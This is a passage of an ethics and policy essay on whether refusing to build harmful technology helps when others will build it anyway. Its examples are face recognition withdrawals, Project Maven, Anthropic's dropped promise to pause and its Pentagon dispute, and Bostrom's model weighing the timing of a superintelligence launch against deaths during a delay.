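In June 2020, during protests over police killings of Black Americans, three large companies limited their sales of face recognition. IBM stopped offering it as a general-purpose product. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, but let groups that rescue trafficking victims keep using it. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights", as quoted in Futurum Group's *IBM, Microsoft and Amazon Suspend Police Access to Facial Recognition Tech*.

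Police could easily buy facial recognition elsewhere. Clearview, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient all told CNN (2020) that they would keep selling to police. A Georgetown Law researcher quoted in Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements* said that lesser-known companies already held most of the contracts. Clearview alone had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada.

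The three companies therefore had little police business to give up. If they had held 10% of police contracts and careless rivals had taken over all of those, total harm, using the figures from the first example, would have risen from 9.6 (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10) to 10. A small effect of the withdrawals on public opinion or the law could have offset that increase.

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did seem to influence each other. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who studies face recognition, told Consumer Reports that IBM's exit increased "the pressure on others to do better right away". Amazon and Microsoft made their announcements within days, though all three were also responding to the same protests.

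The later record is mixed. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021, but Computer Weekly reports that a government inventory published in January 2024 listed an FBI project using Rekognition. Amazon had never promised to stop working with federal agencies. In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract to develop a British biometrics platform with face matching for police and immigration officials, according to Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. TechSpot reported IBM's reply that this was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the platform wasn't general-purpose and didn't do mass surveillance. That is a defensible reading of IBM's words, but few people who praised the withdrawal in 2020 would have expected the contract. Microsoft's restriction on American police is still in place.

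### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme founded in 2017, initially to analyse drone footage with AI. Google was an early contractor. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. It then pledged not to build AI for weapons.

Palantir, a data company, took over the work. By May 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract had passed $1 billion, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, and Tom's Hardware now puts the whole programme at $13 billion. According to a book review in Lawfare, Maven reportedly supported American forces in the first half of 2026 in the war against Iran and in the capture of Venezuela's president.

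Google's exit clearly didn't stop Maven and probably didn't delay it for long. It is less clear that Google left the project to a worse builder. To be the better one, Google would have had to show that it could limit what the military did with its software, and the contract it signed eight years later suggests that this would have been difficult.

Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025, Observatorio Global UDLAP reports. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

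About 600 employees urged Google's management to reject that deal. Organisers of the protest told Space War that nobody could enforce the proposed safeguards on classified networks, because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. If they are right, the third premise fails for this kind of work, because a careful company can't make a system safer once it has given up any say over how the customer uses it.

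Google still turns down some military projects. Tom's Hardware reports that it left a $100 million drone-swarm programme after an internal ethics review, though the official reason was a lack of resources. But a company that refuses for seven years and then returns loses the benefits of both refusing and taking part, because it had no influence on the early design and still supplies the customer.

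### Why Anthropic builds, and its promise to pause

Anthropic justifies building frontier AI by arguing that abstaining would leave the field to less careful developers. For more than two years, it combined this argument with a promise to stop if its precautions were no longer adequate for the danger.

The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules from September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards that each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This limited the argument for staying at the frontier, because at some point Anthropic would stop even if its rivals didn't.

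Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* reports the policy's argument that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, and adds that a pause now depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic has changed the rules several times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

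Given Anthropic's premises, the change makes sense. If rivals are certain to continue and would do more harm, then by the reasoning of the threshold example, a careful company should not stop alone. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. It changed the promise after competition became fiercer, when keeping it would have started to require a sacrifice.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded safety promises from AI companies were worthless. This matters for the first premise because each company's willingness to stop depends partly on whether it expects others to stop, and Anthropic has given its rivals a reason to expect that it won't stop.

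The best evidence for Anthropic's approach is its influence on the law. GovAI says that frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Those laws also apply to careless companies. If a frontier developer helped bring them about, it may have prevented harm that an abstainer could not. But Anthropic may not have needed to train leading models to do this, since a university or research institute can also draft a safety framework. Lawmakers may take a framework more seriously when a company has shown that it can operate under one, though that argument is weaker now that Anthropic has withdrawn the strictest part of its own.

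### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day version 3.0 took effect, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Accepting would have meant giving up two other limits, the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which Anthropic had kept when it loosened its terms for national security customers. Claude was already part of Maven, and let military users query it in ordinary language, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, says that Anthropic refused on 26 February. In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

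Other companies took the work. OpenAI signed a deal in February and said it had kept full control over its safety systems. xAI also has a classified contract. Google followed in April and, according to The Decoder, promised to help the government adjust the company's safety filters on request.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to remove the restrictions that made it more careful than its rivals, even though those rivals were ready to supply the Pentagon instead. The refusal looks odd because two days earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that rivals would continue. By that reasoning, a careful company should perhaps have stayed in the Pentagon to keep xAI out. But Anthropic would have had to give up those restrictions to stay. In the threshold example, a careful builder that accepts a careless builder's terms does 10 units of harm instead of 6. The threshold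 then rises to 10 ÷ 10 = 1, so refusing adds no harm even when a replacement is certain.

That is too simple, because Anthropic might have kept some informal influence and outsiders can't see whether its rivals' terms have led to worse uses. OpenAI and Google also obtained some protections. Their terms might have been weaker if Anthropic had quietly accepted everything, and more than 900 Google employees publicly asked their company to support Anthropic's limits. There is no direct evidence that this affected either contract.

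Courts have so far disagreed about whether the government may punish this kind of refusal. In August 2026 federal judge Rita Lin ruled against the government, saying it had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge replied that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that kind of risk.

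On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the decision stands, the next company to receive such a demand will know what can happen if it refuses, and the Pentagon will find replacements more easily.

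### Does expecting a replacement produce one?

Simpson's complaint that people treat social media as permanent also applies to the first premise. Suppose two companies are each considering a harmful product, and each would abstain if it thought the other was less than 60% likely to build it. If both put the chance at 90%, both build it, and if both put it at 30%, neither does. Their expectations prove correct in both cases, so the technology can be inevitable or avoidable for the same two companies, depending on what they expect of each other.

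Google and Facebook seem to have been in the second position for years. In 2023 Allyn reported that most Silicon Valley watchers thought it was only a matter of time before large companies released face search to stay competitive. Three years later, Meta has prepared such a feature for its glasses but hasn't released it. The forecast may still come true, but the delay is already longer than one would expect for something called "inevitable".

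The reply works only if everyone able to build the technology would hold back under the right conditions. Clearview and PimEyes went ahead regardless of what Google did. Cautious companies can keep one another cautious, but one determined outsider is enough to break the arrangement unless a law stops it.

### Does refusal lead to laws?

Defenders of refusal can answer that it gives legislators time to pass such a law. Microsoft made this point in its 2020 pledge, and that same week Democrats in Congress introduced a police reform bill that would have banned police from running face recognition on body camera footage without a warrant. But in October 2023 the United States still had no federal law on face recognition. The companies' withdrawals may have made the problem seem less urgent, or they may not have mattered much to Congress.

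Laws have also passed without any famous refusal. In 2008, twelve years before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew, Illinois passed a law that penalises companies for scanning residents' faces without consent. A podcast episode from EFF, a digital rights group, describes the law as having effectively curbed face recognition in the state.

Privacy regulators in Canada and Britain have acted against Clearview. A Canadian appeal court confirmed in February 2026 that the company's data collection broke British Columbia's privacy law. Clearview is still fighting a British fine, and it argues that an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. If so, a regulator could limit the careless builder more than Google could have by competing with it.

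Refusal can help by showing lawmakers that a respected company thinks a product is too dangerous to sell. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog told Allyn that it should "really tell you something" when large companies stay out of such a profitable market. Their refusal is useful evidence for legislators because the companies are acting against their financial interest. Still, a company that wants a law should also campaign for one.

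### Acts that are wrong whoever does them

Some people refuse without expecting to change the outcome. Suppose an official asks a doctor to help torture a prisoner, and says that a crueller doctor will do it if she refuses. Most of us think she may refuse, and many think she must. The prisoner might suffer more, but the other doctor would be responsible for that.

This answers the ceding objection well when the task itself is clearly wrong. It supports an engineer who won't work on a weapon that chooses its own human targets, or a company that won't spy on a whole population, however likely it is that someone else would do the work. It also explains why Anthropic could reasonably hold to its two limits while other companies were waiting to sign.

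The answer is less useful for deciding whether to train a general-purpose model. Most of what such a model does is harmless, and the objection to building it is that it could cause a disaster. Someone who refuses because of a risk has to care how large the risk is, and therefore whether refusing reduces it. A researcher could say that gambling with other people's lives without their consent is wrong, even to prevent someone else's worse gamble. That is a serious moral position, but it is harder to hold if everyone would be much safer if she took part.

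It also justifies only refusing to do something oneself. The doctor's reason for declining doesn't tell us whether to close the prison.

### When there are only a few builders

When the market is empty, it matters a lot how many companies could replace one that refuses. If 20 companies each have an independent 20% chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. With three such companies, it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, which is below the 60% threshold. A technology that few can build is therefore a good candidate for refusal, if nobody has started building it.

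Several companies are already building frontier AI, so if one leaves, no one has to take its place for the work to continue. A careful company therefore has to ask what its presence adds to that work.

Suppose three careless developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If a fourth, more careful developer joins them with a 6% chance of its own, the total rises to about 31%. To offset the risk it adds, the newcomer would have to reduce each rival's risk from 10% to about 8%, for example by sharing safety techniques or helping to pass a law. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than "somebody will build it anyway".

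The newcomer could also make its rivals more dangerous by speeding up the race. Allyn recalls that large companies kept powerful chatbots in their laboratories for years and released them only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. If competition from the careful developer led its rivals to take less care, raising each rival's risk from 10% to 11%, the total risk would be about 34%. Anthropic's statement about "heightened competition" shows that a safety-minded company can feel this pressure too, and its own models add to the competition that others face.

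In these sums, the risks are independent and the newcomer takes no business from the others. A careful developer that attracted half of its rivals' customers and researchers might slow them down enough to justify its presence. The main factual question about Anthropic's strategy is whether it has slowed its rivals more than it has spurred them on, and nobody has measured this.

The small number of companies also makes a joint halt more realistic. A company can promise to stop if its main rivals do and if inspectors can check that they have. This promise doesn't leave the field to less careful builders, because it takes effect only when they stop too. A company that says it is racing only because the others are can make the promise to show that it means it.

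Governments would probably have to enforce such an agreement, and they could reach a handful of companies with large data centres more easily than they could reach every maker of face search software. But governments also buy AI from the companies they regulate. The American government has spent much of 2026 in court defending its decision to blacklist a company for keeping two restrictions, and it would have to accept restrictions on its own use of AI before asking every developer to stop.

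## What delaying frontier AI would cost, and who would pay

If every leading developer stopped, no careless rival could take over. But some people who are ill or old might die before the next models could help them, which is the most serious form of the access objection.

Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, made the bluntest case against delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anybody seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and raised the deaths AI might cause. The first point is partly fair, since the best-known pause proposals spare existing tools, but a halt to larger general-purpose models would also delay their medical uses. The second is a bigger problem for Andreessen, who counts only the deaths that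 delay would cause. A regulator who makes a company test a drug before selling it also lets some patients die waiting, but we don't call her a murderer, because the test may save more people than the wait kills.

### The price of one year

Slowing AI would be like testing a drug if the delay prevented more deaths than it caused. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million deaths. By this rough calculation, the delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points.

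Whether a year's delay saves more lives than it loses depends on how dangerous the AI would be and how much of that danger the extra year of safety work removes. If the risk of everyone dying is 10%, the work has to remove only about a twenty-seventh of it. If the risk is 1%, the work has to remove more than a third. If the risk is 0.3%, the delay loses more lives than it saves even if the work removes the risk completely.

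The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions, all of them invented.

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Cost if everyone dies | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 30 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.37 |
| AI prevents a tenth | 6 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.07 |
| AI prevents nine-tenths | 54 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.66 |
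| AI prevents half, and each person saved lives 10 more years | 300 million years of life | 328 billion years of life | 0.09 |
| AI prevents half, and 80 billion future people also count | 30 million lives | 88.2 billion lives | 0.03 |

Counting years of life favours delay if AI would mostly help old people live a little longer, because the average person alive today has about 40 years left to lose. If AI let everyone live for centuries, people would lose those centuries too in a disaster, and the break-even point would go back up. Counting future people favours delay much more, since they can't exist if everyone dies.

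Slow distribution to poor countries reduces the deaths caused by a delay only if something other than the AI is holding those countries back. Suppose a fifth of the 30 million preventable deaths are in rich countries, which benefit at once, and the rest are in poor countries, which benefit 15 years later. If the 15 years start when the AI is ready, a one-year delay still leads to 30 million more deaths in the end, because poor countries then wait until year 16. But if poor countries need those 15 years anyway, for example to get enough nurses and clinics, the delay causes no extra deaths there. The total then falls to 6 million deaths and the break-even point to 0.07.

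Some evidence supports both cases. Many patients in poorer countries die of treatable conditions after reaching a clinic, and they need better care more than new cures. But Penda's clinics in Nairobi were using GPT-4o within a year of its release, though Penda is an unusually well-organised chain.

### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is known for arguing that humanity should avoid extinction for the sake of the enormous number of people who could live in the future. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) instead considers only what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it isn't safe either.

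In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies immediately. If the chance of disaster is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

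The highest risk worth taking depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, that risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Average life expectancy can also obscure how risky a launch is. Life expectancy after a launch is 140 years even with a 90% chance that everybody dies immediately. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die, and his later models allow for this by giving less weight to each extra year. They also include the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer.

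### How long to wait

Suppose people launch superintelligence after t years. Bostrom calculates how many more years the average person can then expect to live:

(1 − e^(−mt)) ÷ m + e^(−mt) × (1 − p × e^(−rt)) × 1,400

Here m is the yearly death rate before the launch, p is the risk of disaster if the launch happened today, and r is how fast safety work reduces that risk. The part before the plus sign is the time people live while they wait. The rest is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

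The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the waits that give the longest life expectancy. This is a selection:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% | Risk today: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
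| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly fall in risk is a share of what remains, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and safety work is slow but still useful, because very fast work soon finishes and work that achieves almost nothing gives little reason to wait.

These waits are probably too short, because the model overstates deaths in the early years. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Among 8.2 billion people, that would be 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the 170,000 a day (about 62 million a year) he cites. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies.

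The correction can be large. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 8 months. With the actual death rate of about 0.73%, it gives almost 12 years. That overestimates the wait, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but even a constant rate of 1% gives nearly 9 years. If the risk starts at 5%, though, launching immediately is still best.

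The results of Bostrom's more elaborate models depend less on the death rate. In these models, he assumes that people care 3% less about each successive year, and that safety researchers learn fastest just after they get a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test the system itself. When he lowered the death rate from that point to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pauses became longer, but not dramatically so unless he also assumed that people care more about the distant future.

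The usual result is a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would build the capable system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully. If safety tests can fail, he recommends a rule instead of a fixed launch date, under which developers launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones.

Bostrom's plan assumes that safety work will speed up enough at the last stage and that developers will be willing to stop when their product is most valuable. Nobody has shown that either is true. Bostrom says the leading companies are only months apart, which would leave the first to reach that stage little time for a voluntary pause. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when the temptation to continue was much weaker.

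### When waiting adds danger

Delay can also raise the risk of disaster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that learns during a pause but faces danger from its existing systems. Suppose the rest of the development path carries a 10% risk, and a month of research removes a fiftieth of that, or 0.2 percentage points. A month's pause then lowers the total risk if existing systems add 0.05 points in that time, but raises it if they add 0.3. This calculation assumes the laboratory resumes at its old pace, but it may go faster because its computing power can grow during the pause.

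Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security might move the work into secret military projects. Faster chips could accumulate during the pause, so that progress jumps when it ends. A temporary halt might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive surveillance system to enforce it.

He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and some make others less likely. A pause that many countries ignore, for example, is unlikely to hold back superintelligence for ever. The list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, with an end date or clear conditions for ending it, and inspectors who can tell whether large data centres are idle. It is a weaker reason to reject every pause, because continuing to build could also go wrong.

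### What the calculation leaves out

The researcher Jan Kulveit objects, in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He accepts that a wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis, which he hasn't done.

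That omission could reverse the result. In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk of disaster can also be read as the share of people expected to die. His simplest model therefore treats a 50% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of half of humanity. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 4 billion people so that the rest could live for centuries. The 50% gamble is arguably worse, because if it fails, nobody is left to have children or remember the dead.

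Another commenter says that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on faint hopes of immortality. That goes too far, since under the simplest model a gamble is worth taking only if it has at least about a 3% chance of success, and no alchemist had that. But the objection still counts against the model, because by its standard people should have taken a potion with a 5% chance of making everyone live 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing them all.

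It is uncertain how much ordinary people care about the distant future. Bostrom points out that governments spend far more on people alive now than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. A commenter who agrees with him cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. However, a voter can care less about people a million years from now than about people alive today and still want her grandchildren to have grandchildren. As the table in the first calculation shows, giving even modest weight to future people changes the break-even point substantially.

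Bostrom says he doesn't endorse this viewpoint as the whole truth, and that his results support no particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper as a general case for speed anyway. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that ends "so we should go for it" and leaves out the most important condition.

### Who would gain first

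Delay would harm some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and may not survive a long wait, so they should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. If a government gives extra weight to the worst-off, in line with many theories of justice, the best launch date moves earlier.

The privilege objection is strongest here, because a healthy professional of 35 can wait ten years for a safer launch, but a woman of 80 with heart disease probably can't. Bostrom rejects the reply that the old have already had their share of life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Relatives and other representatives underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

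His argument about poverty is less convincing. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger. But the main question for the poor may be how the benefits would be shared, and he leaves that aside except to say that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others.

In the version of his model in which superintelligence adds 20 years of life, someone who gets the new medicine immediately should accept a risk of up to 33%. If it reaches her 20 years later, she has about a 61% chance of living to receive it, and her limit falls to 23%. If it never reaches her, she shares the danger and gets nothing, so she should accept no risk. If the gain is 1,400 years, a 20-year wait hardly matters, because her limit is still about 95%. The poor therefore have a strong interest in speed only if the gain is enormous or somebody makes sure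 they receive it.

A developer or government that uses the world's poor as a reason to hurry should say how the medicine will reach them. Public funding and a commitment to share patents would make the claim much more believable.

### What the seller's promise is worth

People who refuse a technology often say that its sellers have a reason to exaggerate its benefits, and Andreessen profits if AI companies do well. He answers a version of this charge by citing the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. Even if that is right, 2% of the value of a cure for ageing would be a fortune, and ample reason to overstate the chance of finding one.

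Bostrom isn't selling anything, but he mostly assumes the medical benefits. He supports the claim that superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore youth by citing three works, including one of his own and one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He also says that AI just short of superintelligence is unlikely to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to spread around the world. A superintelligence might shorten the trials, but it would still need patients to test treatments on and factories to make them. Yet in his model, death rates fall on the day superintelligence is launched.

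Doubt about AI's benefits doesn't always strengthen the case for delay, because an AI too weak to cure ageing may also be too weak to kill everyone. If developers have only a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence, its expected benefit and expected danger are both a fifth of what they would be if it were certain, so the balance between them doesn't change. A critic who thinks superintelligence is sales talk should therefore worry less about extinction too, and needs other grounds for a halt, such as the harm AI does today.

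Doubts only about the medical benefits strengthen the case for delay. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive, but there is only a 20% chance that it leads to treatments that prevent half of all deaths. The expected number of deaths from a year's delay falls from 30 million to 6 million, while the danger from superintelligence stays the same. The Nairobi trial suggests that better medical decisions don't always make patients healthier, though it provides little evidence about a system that might invent new drugs.

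### Who may refuse for everyone?

Defenders of community refusal usually say that the people affected by a technology should decide whether to have it. This works fairly well for a school or a town, though people there disagree too. But frontier AI affects everybody, so people who dislike the decision can't escape its effects by moving elsewhere.

Opinions also differ by region. In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. But *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. If that excitement extends to more advanced systems, an American halt could override the wishes of people elsewhere who want them, although an American launch could also endanger people who don't. The excitement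 may not extend that far, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still want developers to slow down. A government also can't work out from the answer "too fast" whether to wait six months or thirty years.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Bostrom has missed the most important question. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He accepts that requiring everybody's agreement would amount to a complete ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. That is a guess, but a survey could easily test it.

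Bostrom replies to Kulveit that the patient makes the final decision about surgery, but a calculation of the risks can inform that decision whoever makes it. That is a fair defence of calculating the risks. But a patient can refuse surgery without affecting other patients, whereas superintelligence would affect everyone, including those who refused it.

Häggström's standard favors not launching. If 45% of people wanted a launch, 40% opposed it and the rest were unsure, there would be no launch. He could reply that a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to refrain. That seems right for a company that decides not to build, but less clearly right for a government that stops others from building, since a dying patient who would accept the risk could complain that strangers had refused treatment on her behalf.

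Still, there is good reason to ask more of those who want to launch than of those who want to delay, because people can end a delay but can't reverse an extinction. Deaths during the delay are also irreversible, so this argument supports a limited delay with regular reviews much better than a permanent ban.

Voters could also choose a length of time instead of answering yes or no. Suppose five groups of equal size want no delay, delays of one, three and ten years, and a permanent ban, and each prefers whatever comes closest to its own choice. A three-year delay would beat any shorter one with the votes of the three groups that want at least three years, and any longer one with the votes of the three that want three years or less. The vote would give no extra weight to the loudest people or to those with the most at stake, so someone with a year to live would be outvoted.

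No institution exists that could hold such a vote, so governments would have to negotiate. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time. Those two governments represent about a fifth of humanity, far more than the board of an AI company does, but they would still be deciding for Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia. They could give other countries a say in when the pause ends and allow specialised medical AI to continue. Bostrom says that if such AI produced a breakthrough against ageing, it would be worth waiting much longer for superintelligence.

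Under the Privilege Principle, rich countries that order a delay in frontier AI because they can wait should compensate people who can't. They could provide some of that compensation by training clinical staff and paying for existing medicines in poor countries. This would save lives during the delay and prepare those countries to use new treatments when they arrive.
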